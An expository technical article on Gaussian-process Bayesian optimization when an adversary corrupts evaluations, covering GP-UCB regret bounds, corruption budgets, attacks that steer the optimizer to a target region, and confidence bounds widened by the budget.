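# Bayesian optimization with corrupted evaluations and perturbed inputs

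## Optimizing an unknown function from noisy evaluations

Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for finding the maximum of a function that has no known formula and is slow or expensive to evaluate. The function might give the accuracy of a machine-learning system for each setting of its training parameters, or the speed of a walking robot for each gait. These methods evaluate the function at a few inputs, fit a statistical model to the results and use the model to pick the next input. Such heuristics date back at least to the 1970s, but guarantees on how fast they work came much later, and most treat errors in the evaluations as random noise. That assumption does not cover an adversary who harms the result by altering the reported values during the search or by moving the chosen input afterward.

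Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use a homely example: finding the hottest spot in a building with a network of temperature sensors. Switching on a sensor drains its battery, so the fewer readings the better. The inputs are the sensor locations, and the objective $f(x)$ is the true temperature at location $x$. An evaluation at $x_t$ returns

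$$y_t = f(x_t) + z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the random error of the reading. Their data came from 46 sensors at Intel Research Berkeley, with a reading every minute for five days. One can hope to find the hottest spot without trying all 46 because nearby sensors tend to show similar temperatures.

### The Gaussian process model

The kernel $k(x,x')$ measures that similarity. A Gaussian process (GP) treats the values of $f$ at all inputs as jointly Gaussian random variables. Before any evaluation, each value has mean zero (after subtracting the average temperature), and the covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ is $k(x,x')$. It is convenient to scale the values so that $k(x,x)=1$. For the sensors, Srinivas and colleagues computed the kernel from the first two-thirds of the data and ran their searches on the rest.

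After $t$ evaluations the model is still Gaussian at every input, with posterior mean and variance

$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the column of the $t$ reported values, $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ is the column of kernel values between $x$ and each input evaluated so far, $\mathbf{K}_t$ is the $t\times t$ matrix of kernel values among those inputs, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The number $\lambda>0$ is the noise variance the model assumes, which may differ from the true variance. A larger $\lambda$ gives each reading less weight and pulls the fit toward zero.

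The matrices reduce to single numbers when there is only one evaluation. Suppose $\lambda=0.25$ and the first sensor reads 2 units above average. The posterior at that sensor has mean $2/1.25=1.6$ and variance $1-1/1.25=0.2$. The posterior at a neighbour with kernel value 0.8 has mean $0.8\times 1.6=1.28$ and variance $1-0.64/1.25\approx 0.49$. A sensor far enough away to have kernel value zero keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1.

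The reported values $\mathbf{y}_t$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the first sensor had read $-2$ or 200, every variance above would be the same. The values affect the variance only indirectly, by helping to decide where the next evaluation goes. So if somebody supplies a false reading, it shrinks the model's stated uncertainty exactly as much as a true one would.

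### The norm bound and the confidence bounds

A guarantee requires some assumption about $f$, because if $f$ can jump arbitrarily, its maximum could be anywhere. One option is to assume that $f$ is a random draw from the GP. The other is to treat $f$ as a fixed function and limit its roughness. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, and Cai and Scarlett (2021), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, both take the second option and use the GP only to fit curves.

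The measure of roughness comes from the kernel. Take all functions of the form $f(x)=\sum_i a_i k(x_i,x)$, together with their limits. This collection is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of $k$, and the squared norm of such a sum is $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i,x_j)$. The assumption is $\lVert f\rVert_k \le B$. With $k(x,x)=1$, what it buys is a limit on how far two values can lie apart:

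$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le B\sqrt{2\,(1-k(x,x'))}.$$

The function's values at two sensors with kernel value 0.8 can differ by at most about $0.63B$. The same function can have a large norm under one kernel and a small norm under another, so $B$ is meaningful only once the kernel is fixed. Neither of the two options is a special case of the other. As Srinivas and colleagues point out, a random draw from the GP has infinite norm with probability one, so a theorem for functions with bounded norm does not cover the functions that the GP would generate.

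Given the norm bound, one can put an interval around the posterior mean that contains the truth. Bogunovic and colleagues state the result, which they credit to Abbasi-Yadkori, for independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(x)-\mu_{t-1}(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x) \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and all } t, \qquad \beta_t = B + \frac{s}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1}+\ln\tfrac1\delta\right)}.$$

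The first term, $B$, covers the error the fit would make even with noiseless evaluations, because $\lambda$ pulls the fit toward zero. The second term covers the noise and contains the information gain $\gamma_{t-1}$, which measures the problem's complexity and is defined below.

That $\gamma$ widens the intervals to account for choosing inputs in response to earlier readings. If all the inputs are fixed beforehand, the known intervals widen only logarithmically with the number of evaluations, under suitable conditions on the kernel. Whether an adaptive search needs wider intervals was an open question for some years. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) constructs a kernel on a two-dimensional domain for which it does, and shows that no interval of this form can be narrower than the one with $\gamma$ by more than a constant factor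 for that kernel. The question is still open for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, which are the most commonly used.

### GP-UCB and regret

The standard algorithm, GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), always evaluates the input whose value could be highest according to the interval:

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\; \mu_{t-1}(x)+\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

In the example with one reading, $\beta=2$ gives upper bounds of 2.49 at the first sensor, 2.68 at its neighbour and 2 at the distant one, so the neighbour is next. With $\beta=5$ the bounds are 3.84, 4.77 and 5, so the distant sensor is next instead. A wider interval means more exploration, which uses evaluations in places that turn out to be cold.

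Two measures of failure are in common use. The cumulative regret adds up the shortfall of every evaluation,

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(x^*)-f(x_t)\big),$$

where $x^*$ is a maximizer of $f$. The simple regret is the shortfall $f(x^*)-f(x^{(T)})$ of one input $x^{(T)}$ that the algorithm reports at the end. Someone who pays for each bad trial cares about the first, and someone who only wants the final answer cares about the second. Both use the true values of $f$, which the algorithm never gets to see. If $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$ (if it is "sublinear"), the average shortfall goes to zero, and the best input evaluated so far is at least as good as that average. Picking it out from noisy readings is a further step.

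The proof that GP-UCB has small regret is short, and most of the work on corrupted evaluations reuses its skeleton. Assume that the confidence bounds hold. Then $f(x^*)$ is at most the upper bound at $x^*$, which is at most the upper bound at $x_t$, because $x_t$ has the highest one. And $f(x_t)$ is at least the lower bound at $x_t$. The shortfall in round $t$ is therefore no more than the full width of the interval at the chosen input, $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. Summing over rounds and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

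$$R_T \le 2\beta_T\sqrt{T\textstyle\sum_{t}\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}.$$

What remains is to limit the sum of the variances. Each evaluation at an uncertain input yields information about $f$, and there is only so much to be had. Srinivas and colleagues show that the sum is at most a constant times $\gamma_T$, so that $R_T \le \beta_T\sqrt{C_1 T\gamma_T}$ with $C_1 = 8/\ln(1+1/\lambda)$. Putting in the formula for $\beta_T$ gives the ordinary regret bound:

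$$R_T = O\!\left(\big(B+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\big)\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+\gamma_T\sqrt{T}\right).$$

The theoretical constants are conservative. In simulations with functions drawn from a GP, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing their theoretical value of $\beta^2$ by five. On the Berkeley sensors, averaged over 2,000 temperature patterns, GP-UCB did about as well as expected improvement, an older heuristic without such a guarantee. It did clearly better than evaluating wherever the mean alone or the variance alone was highest.

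### Information gain

The quantity $\gamma_T$ is the largest amount of information that $T$ evaluations can carry about $f$ under the model:

$$\gamma_T=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\tfrac12\ln\det\!\left(\mathbf{I}+\lambda^{-1}\mathbf{K}_T\right).$$

Two extreme cases give a feel for it. If all inputs were unrelated to each other, each new one would add $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/\lambda)$, and $\gamma_T$ would grow in proportion to $T$. If there were only one input to evaluate, $T$ readings would give $\tfrac12\ln(1+T/\lambda)$, which hardly grows at all. Real kernels lie in between. Three of them recur in this literature, here for inputs with $d$ coordinates:

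- The linear kernel $k(x,x')=x^\top x'$ describes linear functions. Its $\gamma_T$ is $O(d\log T)$.
- The squared exponential kernel $k(x,x')=\exp(-r^2/2l^2)$, where $r$ is the distance between the inputs and $l$ a length scale, describes extremely smooth functions. Its $\gamma_T$ grows as $(\log T)^{d+1}/(\log\log T)^d$.
- The Matérn kernel $k(x,x')=\frac{2^{1-\nu}}{\Gamma(\nu)}\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,r}{l}\right)^{\nu}J_\nu\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,r}{l}\right)$, with $\Gamma$ the gamma function and $J_\nu$ a modified Bessel function, has a dial for smoothness: the smaller $\nu$, the rougher the functions. Its $\gamma_T$ grows as $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$.

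Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026) proved in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* that the last two rates are both upper and lower bounds, up to constant factors. Older papers, including that of Bogunovic and colleagues, use the weaker rates of Srinivas and colleagues, and for the Matérn kernel the difference is large. With $d=2$ and $\nu=2.5$, the old exponent is 6/11 and the new one is 2/7. The regret bound $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ exceeds $T$ with the old exponent, which makes it uninformative, but is about $T^{0.79}$ with the new one.

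The term $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ in the ordinary regret bound is sublinear for the Matérn kernel only if $\nu>d/2$, so the bound is uninformative for rough functions in many dimensions. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) fixes this by letting $\lambda$ grow with the number of rounds, which gives GP-UCB a regret of about $T^{(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)}$, sublinear for every $\nu>0$.

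More elaborate algorithms achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ up to logarithmic factors, for instance by collecting evaluations in batches so that the narrower intervals for pre-chosen inputs apply. This rate is nearly optimal. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, showed that for any non-constant continuous kernel on a compact domain, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T/\log T}$ on some function within the norm bound. It is not known whether GP-UCB can also achieve this rate. Wang and Zhang (2023), in *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism*, give a reason to doubt it by showing that GP-UCB cannot do so with Matérn kernels and the settings of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ that Whitehouse and colleagues use. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper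 Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives a better bound for plain GP-UCB when $f$ is a random draw from the GP, with regret of about $\sqrt T$ for the squared exponential kernel and for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels.

### The assumption about noise

All of these upper bounds assume that the errors $z_t$ are independent with mean zero, or a slightly weaker condition. Srinivas and colleagues, for example, require only that each error is bounded and has mean zero given everything that came before. Under either condition, no error is biased upward or downward given the past, so the errors average out as readings accumulate.

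Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and one sensor gets 100 readings. Their average is typically within 0.05 of the truth. If somebody holds a match under the sensor and every reading comes out one unit too high, the average is off by about one unit, whether there are 100 readings or 10,000. The posterior variance after 100 readings is still $\lambda/(100+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.25$ and $\beta=5$, the confidence interval extends only 0.25 to either side of the mean, so it excludes the truth and the first step of the regret proof fails.

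Bogunovic and colleagues sort earlier work on robust GP optimization by whether the disturbance hits the input or the output, whether it affects all samples or only the final reported point, and whether it is random or adversarial. The table classifies the main cases by these features. An adversary who could alter the readings without limit could make any search useless, so the second row caps the total size of the alterations at a corruption budget $C$. In the last row, the adversary can move the input only within a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, and the goal becomes finding a stable optimum, an input whose value stays high under any such move.

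| What changes | When | Who or what causes it | Form it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Every evaluation | Chance | Ordinary noise $z_t$ |
| Values | Any evaluation, within a total budget $C$ | An adversary | Corruption $c_t$ on top of the noise |
| Inputs | Every evaluation | Chance | Random error in where the evaluation takes place |
| Inputs | Only the final choice | An adversary | A shift of the reported input by up to $\varepsilon$ |

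## The corruption budget and how it misleads a standard optimizer

An adversary who alters reported values adds an amount $c_t$, positive or negative, to the reading in round $t$. The evaluation at $x_t$ then returns

$$y_t = f(x_t) + z_t + c_t,$$

and the optimizer sees only the sum. The corruption budget $C$ limits the summed absolute size of the corruptions over all $T$ rounds. (Some work limits the number of corrupted readings instead.) The budget puts no condition on timing. A budget of 30 pays for a hundred corruptions of 0.3 or ten of 3, and the adversary can use them all in the first rounds, when the optimizer knows least.

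### Two budgets and two adversaries

Let $c_t(x)$ be the amount that the adversary would add in round $t$ if the evaluation took place at $x$. Bogunovic and colleagues count the largest corruption at any input, whether or not the optimizer goes there:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{x}|c_t(x)|\le C.$$

Han and Scarlett (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*, count only the corruptions that the adversary actually applies:

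$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}|c_t(x_t)|\le C.$$

The applied sum can never exceed the sum of maxima, so the same number $C$ leaves the adversary more freedom in the applied version.

The two versions go with different assumptions about what the adversary knows. In the protocol of Bogunovic and colleagues, the optimizer first chooses a probability distribution over inputs. The adversary, who knows $f$, the whole history and this distribution, then fixes $c_t(x)$ for every $x$ before the optimizer draws $x_t$. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the adversary moves last, after seeing the chosen input and the observation noise.

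Suppose an optimizer spends nearly all its rounds at one sensor but checks another with probability 0.01 in each round. An adversary who sees the choice first can falsify every check by 0.3, using 0.3 of the corruption budget each time, or about 3 per thousand rounds. An adversary who knows only the probability has to corrupt the second sensor in every round, which uses 300 per thousand rounds. Randomizing therefore protects the optimizer only against an adversary who cannot see the draw.

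*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference in knowledge and the difference in counting are equivalent. An adversary who waits to see the choice could just as well decide beforehand how to corrupt the evaluation at each possible input. Both adversaries can therefore plan the whole function $c_t$ in advance, and they differ only in what counts against their budgets. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) works out how this difference affects regret for $K$ unrelated options, and Liu and colleagues do so for linear functions with $d$ coordinates. The table gives the extra regret that even the best algorithm incurs when it knows the budget, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

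| | Sum of maxima | Sum of applied corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary knows | The probabilities of the next choice | The choice itself |
| Term in Liu and colleagues | Weak corruption | Strong corruption |
| Term in Wang and colleagues | Corruption | Attack |
| Extra regret, $K$ unrelated options | $C$ | $KC$ |
| Extra regret, linear function | $\sqrt d\,C$ | $dC$ |

GP-UCB is deterministic, so anyone who knows the algorithm and the past readings can compute the next input. The adversary can therefore set $c_t(x)$ to zero everywhere else, which makes the two sums equal. Liu and colleagues prove that, with linear functions, every deterministic algorithm incurs the extra regret $dC$ even when the budget is the sum of the maxima.

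An adversary who sees the learner's action also has more power than one who only changes the objective from round to round. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies a learner who faces both, and notes that the corruptions cannot be treated as part of the changing objective because they depend on the action the learner draws.

### Regret on true and on corrupted values

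The regret $R_T$ uses the true values of $f$. One could also score the optimizer on the corrupted values $f(x)+c_t(x)$, as if the adversary had really changed the rewards. This alters the regret in two places. The total of the best fixed input changes by at most $C$, since no input's corruptions can add up to more than that. The total that the optimizer collects also changes by at most $C$. Therefore

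$$\left|\,R_T-\Big(\max_x\sum_{t=1}^T\big(f(x)+c_t(x)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^T\big(f(x_t)+c_t(x_t)\big)\Big)\right|\le 2C.$$

The argument works for the applied version of the budget too, if corruptions that the adversary planned but never applied count as zero.

A difference of $2C$ is harmless when the regret bound already contains a term of order $C$ or larger, but it matters when $C$ is comparable to $T$. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, give an example with two options whose true rewards are always 0 and 1. In each round the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, which makes the options indistinguishable and uses about $T/2$ of corruption in total. Every algorithm must then have regret proportional to $T$ on the true values. Exp3, an algorithm that randomizes its choices to handle arbitrary rewards, has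 regret of order $\sqrt T$ on the corrupted values, because neither option was better than the other on those values.

The appropriate measure depends on whether the corruption changes what the user receives. In click fraud, programs imitate people who click on an advertisement or who see it and ignore it. The advertiser wants to know what real people do, so Gupta and colleagues argue for scoring on uncorrupted values. Uncorrupted values are also appropriate when a temperature reading is false, because the error doesn't change the room's temperature.

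### From finite-armed bandits to functions

The corruption budget comes from work on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options, called arms, and observes a random reward. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced it for situations in which most of the data follow a stable pattern and a small part does not. Its examples include click fraud and fake restaurant reviews posted by a competitor. Corruption can also occur without malice, as when building work next door lowers a good restaurant's ratings for a month.

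Standard algorithms are fragile because they make most of their decisions early. Active arm elimination, for example, tries all arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. Over $T$ rounds, it may base these decisions on a number of trials that grows only like $\log T$. An adversary who corrupts just those trials can make the algorithm drop the best arm.

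Lykouris and colleagues' answer is to run about $\log T$ copies of the elimination algorithm and to use the $\ell$-th copy with probability $2^{-\ell}$. A copy that the learner uses in one round out of 64 sees on average only one sixty-fourth of the corruption. It learns slowly but reliably, and whatever it eliminates, the faster copies must drop as well. The regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{KC+\log T}{\Delta(a)}$$

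up to logarithmic factors, where $a^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta(a)$ is the amount by which arm $a$ falls short of it. The dependence on $C$ is multiplicative: up to a factor of $K$, the budget multiplies the ordinary regret bound $\sum 1/\Delta(a)$.

A year later Gupta and colleagues made the dependence additive, with a bound of order $KC+\sum 1/\Delta(a)$, again up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs of increasing length and tries an arm less often the worse that arm looked in the previous epoch. It never stops trying an arm entirely, and false data directly influence only the next epoch. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the ordinary regret with 10 arms, a million rounds and gaps of $\sqrt{K/T}\approx 0.003$ is about $\sqrt{KT}\approx 3{,}200$. The additive term $KC$ reaches that size only at $C\approx 320$, whereas the multiplicative bound is $K^{1.5}C\sqrt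 T\approx 32{,}000\,C$, which exceeds the number of rounds once $C$ passes 32.

Some dependence on $C$ is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues consider two arms whose rewards differ by 1 and an adversary who makes them look identical for the first $C$ rounds. The learner can only guess, so its expected regret over those rounds is $C/2$.

Other researchers have extended the model to more bandit problems. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists versions for arms that form a graph, for several cooperating learners, and for dueling bandits, in which the learner compares arms in pairs. In *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) achieve both valid statistical inference and low regret while the corruption stays below order $\sqrt T$.

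Gupta and colleagues left open the linear and contextual versions, in which the rewards of different arms are related. Bogunovic and colleagues took up the general case of functions with a bounded RKHS norm. When inputs are related, a corrupted reading changes the estimates at neighbouring inputs, just as an uncorrupted one does. In the earlier example of two sensors with kernel value 0.8 and $\lambda=0.25$, an adversary who subtracts 1 from the first reading at one sensor lowers the posterior mean by 0.8 there and by 0.64 at the neighbour, where nobody has taken a reading. The neighbour's variance shrinks as it would after an uncorrupted reading. Uncorrupted readings nearby would correct the error, but the optimizer has to go back to collect them.

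The finite-armed bounds are also uninformative on a continuous domain. $KC$ is infinite because there are infinitely many inputs, and $\sum 1/\Delta(a)$ is infinite because inputs close to the maximizer have gaps close to zero. Parallel work on linear bandits avoided this problem by comparing only the corners of the domain, where a linear function has its maximum. Bogunovic and colleagues see no apparent way to extend this approach to general kernels.

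### A two-input example

Corruption can mislead a standard optimizer even when the inputs are unrelated. For example, suppose two unrelated inputs $a$ and $b$ have true values 1.0 and 0.8. With $\lambda=1$, the posterior standard deviation at an input evaluated $n$ times is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, so $\beta=2$ gives a confidence half-width of $2/\sqrt{n+1}$. To simplify the arithmetic, this example omits noise and uses the plain average of the readings at each input as its posterior mean.

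Without an adversary, GP-UCB does well. The upper bound of $a$ never falls below 1.0, and the upper bound of $b$ falls to $0.8+2/\sqrt{100}=1.0$ after 99 evaluations of $b$. GP-UCB therefore evaluates $b$ at most 99 times, and the regret never exceeds 20, however long the search runs.

Now let an adversary subtract 0.3 from every reading at $a$, which makes it look like an input worth 0.7. After 399 evaluations of $a$ its upper bound is

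$$0.7+\frac{2}{\sqrt{400}}=0.8,$$

and the upper bound of $b$ never drops that low. About 400 evaluations of $a$ and a budget of about 120 are thus enough to make GP-UCB abandon the better input for good. From then on the regret grows by 0.2 in every round, and the adversary has nothing more to pay.

The optimizer begins to favour $b$ much earlier, because it always compares the two upper bounds. After 1,000 rounds it has evaluated $a$ only about 140 times, the adversary's total corruption is 42, and the regret is about 170. After 10,000 rounds the total corruption is about 83 and the regret is about 1,950.

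GP-UCB recovers if the budget runs out early enough. With $C=60$, the adversary can falsify 200 readings at $a$. The next reading there is an uncorrupted 1.0, which raises the average by more than the interval shrinks, so the upper bound of $a$ rises and GP-UCB stays at $a$ from then on. By then it has evaluated $b$ about 2,400 times, so the regret stops growing at roughly 475, still nearly eight times the budget.

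Subtracting 0.3 is a cautious way to attack. Larger corruptions cost more each, but GP-UCB gives up on $a$ so much sooner that the total falls:

| Subtracted from each reading at $a$ | Evaluations of $a$ before GP-UCB abandons it | Total budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | It never does | Grows by 0.1 per round |
| 0.25 | 1,599 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 399 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 6 |

In the top row the two inputs look exactly alike. GP-UCB splits its evaluations between them, and the adversary has to keep paying forever.

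Bogunovic and colleagues illustrate the same failure on a one-variable function with a global maximum and a lower local one. Their adversary subtracts a third of the global maximum's height from every reading in a region around that maximum, up to a total of $C=3.5$. Over 50 evaluations, GP-UCB rules out that region early and keeps sampling around the lower peak. Under the same corruption, a version with wider confidence bounds finds the true maximum after the budget runs out. This is a single run on a function they chose to show the failure, so it shows that a small budget can cause the failure but not how often it does.

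### Attacks on GP bandits

Han and Scarlett study that question from the attacker's side. Their adversary tries to steer the optimizer into a chosen target region, not just to cause high regret. It does this by setting $c_t=\tilde f(x_t)-f(x_t)$, so that the optimizer sees the values of a different function $\tilde f$. This function equals $f$ inside the target region and is lower outside it, so that its maximum lies in the target. Once the optimizer settles there, the readings are uncorrupted and the attack uses no more of the corruption budget. Because they consider deterministic algorithms, Han and Scarlett assume throughout that the adversary knows $x_t$. Their attacks differ in how they construct $\tilde f$.

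| Attack | Value that the adversary reports outside the target | What the adversary must know about $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | $f$ minus a bump at each rival peak | Where the rival peaks are, and how high and wide |
| Clipping | $f(x)$ or the target's best value minus $\Delta$, whichever is lower | The value of $f$ at each chosen input and the best value in the target |
| Aggressive subtraction | $f(x)-h_{\max}$ everywhere | Only that $h_{\max}$ is large enough and the target has a suitable local peak |

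In the two-input example, with $b$ as the target, all the attacks have the same effect. Clipping with $\Delta=0.1$ lowers the reported value of $a$ to $0.8-0.1=0.7$, as does subtracting 0.3.

Han and Scarlett's theorem gives conditions under which such an attack must succeed. Every input whose value under $\tilde f$ is within $\Delta$ of the best has to lie in the target, and the adversary must leave it unaltered. No single corruption may exceed some $B_0$, and $\tilde f$ must itself satisfy the norm bound $B$. Suppose also that without an adversary the algorithm, with probability at least $1-\delta$, picks inputs more than $\Delta$ below the maximum at most $N_0$ times. Then, with the same probability, a budget of

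$$C\le B_0N_0$$

forces all but a vanishing fraction of the choices into the target, provided that $N_0$ grows more slowly than $T$.

The proof uses the optimizer's own guarantee to bound the corruption the adversary needs. The readings look exactly like noisy readings of $\tilde f$, which satisfies the norm bound. The guarantee therefore applies to $\tilde f$, and the optimizer will choose inputs that are clearly bad under $\tilde f$ at most $N_0$ times. Each of these choices uses at most $B_0$ of the adversary's budget, and the others use none. In the two-input example, $B_0=0.3$ and $N_0=399$, so the total corruption is at most $B_0N_0=119.7$.

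For GP-UCB, $N_0$ is the largest $N$ that satisfies $N\le \kappa\,\gamma_N\beta_T^2/\Delta^2$, where $\kappa$ depends only on $\lambda$. With sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels, $N_0$ grows slowly with the number of rounds, for instance as $\sqrt T$ or $T^{0.1}$. Han and Scarlett also study an elimination algorithm that evaluates the most uncertain input among those that could still be the best. For sufficiently smooth functions, the budget needed to attack this algorithm does not grow with $T$.

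An algorithm that makes fewer bad choices can therefore be attacked with a smaller budget. Wang and colleagues state a general form of this for finitely many arms: if an algorithm has regret $R_T$ without an adversary, then some attack with a budget of order $R_T$ gives it regret proportional to $T$. Algorithms designed for arbitrary changes in the rewards are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) gives an attack that makes every algorithm with sublinear regret choose a target arm in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, with total corruption that grows more slowly than $T$.

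Han and Scarlett prove that their theorem's conditions are sufficient but do not claim that all of them are necessary. Clipping breaks the norm bound and often works anyway. Attacks are harder when the function keeps rising outside the target region. Any smooth change that lowers the values just outside also disturbs the best values just inside, so the adversary has to keep corrupting evaluations after the optimizer arrives. The smallest budget that allows a successful attack was unknown when Han and Scarlett wrote, even for linear functions.

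The experiments cover eleven attack problems, from one-dimensional test functions to a task in which a robot pushes an object toward a goal. The optimizer was GP-UCB with a Matérn kernel ($\nu=5/2$), run for 100 or 250 evaluations. Each attack ran 300 times per problem, with 30 settings of its strength and 10 starting conditions, and had no cap on its budget. The success rate is the share of chosen inputs that lie in the target. The budget used is the sum of the corruptions divided by the function's range (its maximum minus its minimum).

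Han and Scarlett plot success rates against total corruption and give no table of averages. On most problems, some attack setting succeeded with total corruption no greater than about the function's range, or an average of 1% of the range over 100 evaluations. Clipping gave the best trade-off on most functions, including the robot task. The subtraction attacks usually came next, although they had trouble reaching high success rates on a function with several separate peaks. Han and Scarlett did not try them in three or more dimensions, where the bumps are hard to place. Aggressive subtraction usually needed more corruption, but it worked without knowledge of $f$. It was the best attack on a bowl-shaped function with a single peak, because clipping creates a wide plateau there that GP-UCB spends a long time exploring. Subtraction keeps the slope, so GP-UCB moves away sooner.

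The attack's success and the amount of corruption it used depended heavily on its strength. On one test function, clipping with $\Delta=0$ used a lot of corruption and still failed. As in the top row of the two-input table, the inputs outside the target looked as good as the best one inside, so GP-UCB kept returning to them. The most efficient setting was $\Delta=17.8$, and $\Delta=42.5$ used more corruption without a significant gain in success. Since an attacker can rarely know the best setting in advance, Han and Scarlett recommend choosing a $\Delta$ that may be too large over one that may be too small.

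Each of these low corruption totals is the best result from 30 attack settings, chosen in hindsight, so they apply to a well-prepared attacker. They also depend on the optimizer's settings. Han and Scarlett used $\beta_t=\sqrt{0.5\ln(2t)}$, which stays below 1.8 over 250 rounds and probably gives narrower confidence intervals than the theoretical value would. With narrower intervals, the optimizer stops sampling an input sooner. Smoother kernels were easier to attack, as the theorem would suggest. The squared exponential kernel was the easiest, followed by the Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$ and then the one with $\nu=3/2$. In a small test on three one-dimensional functions, Han and Scarlett also let the attack adjust its strength, weakening it by 10% whenever GP-UCB had chosen the target three times in a row and strengthening it by 10% otherwise. This greatly improved the results of settings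 that had done badly when fixed, so an attacker may not need much tuning beforehand.

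## Widening the confidence bounds by the size of the budget

In the two-input example, GP-UCB stops sampling the better input because its confidence interval there no longer contains the true value. If the corruption budget $C$ is known, the optimizer can prevent this by widening every interval enough to cover the largest error the adversary could have caused. Bogunovic and colleagues develop this approach first for known $C$, then for corruption known to be either zero or at most $C$, and finally for unknown $C$.

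### How far corruption can move the posterior mean

The adversary's influence is easy to isolate because the posterior mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The weights for an input $x$ are $\mathbf{w}=(\mathbf{K}_t+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x)$, and they depend on where the evaluations took place but not on the values. Let $\tilde\mu_t(x)$ be the mean computed from the corrupted readings, and $\mu_t(x)$ the mean that the same inputs would have given without corruption. With $\mathbf{c}$ for the column of applied corruptions,

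$$\tilde\mu_t(x)-\mu_t(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}w_i c_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |\tilde\mu_t(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where both norms are Euclidean.

The weights cannot be large where the posterior variance is small. In the GP model, $\sigma_t^2(x)$ is the expected squared error of predicting $f(x)$ by the weighted sum of readings. This error has two independent sources. The weighted sum of the true values may miss $f(x)$, and each reading carries noise of variance $\lambda$. The noise contributes exactly $\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$, hence

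$$\sigma_t^2(x)\ge\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\le\frac{\sigma_t(x)}{\sqrt\lambda}.$$

The inequality depends only on the formulas, so it also holds when $f$ is a fixed function rather than a random draw. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021) show in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* that the rest of the variance is then the largest squared error the weighted sum can make on noiseless readings of any function with norm at most 1.

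Finally, the Euclidean norm of a list of numbers is never more than the sum of their absolute values, so $\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert\le C$. Putting the pieces together gives the posterior-shift lemma:

$$|\tilde\mu_t(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\frac{C\,\sigma_t(x)}{\sqrt\lambda}.$$

In the earlier example of one false sensor reading, the mean moved by 0.8 at that sensor and by 0.64 at its neighbour. The lemma bounds these shifts by 0.89 and 1.40.

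The argument holds however the adversary picks the corruptions, even if it sees the chosen input and the noise beforehand. Only the corruptions it applies count against the budget.

### The widened rule and its regret

The ordinary confidence bounds still hold around $\mu_{t-1}$, the mean of the uncorrupted readings. The optimizer cannot compute that mean, but it knows how far away it can be. Adding the two distances gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

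$$|f(x)-\tilde\mu_{t-1}(x)|\le\left(\beta_t+\frac{C}{\sqrt\lambda}\right)\sigma_{t-1}(x)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and all }t.$$

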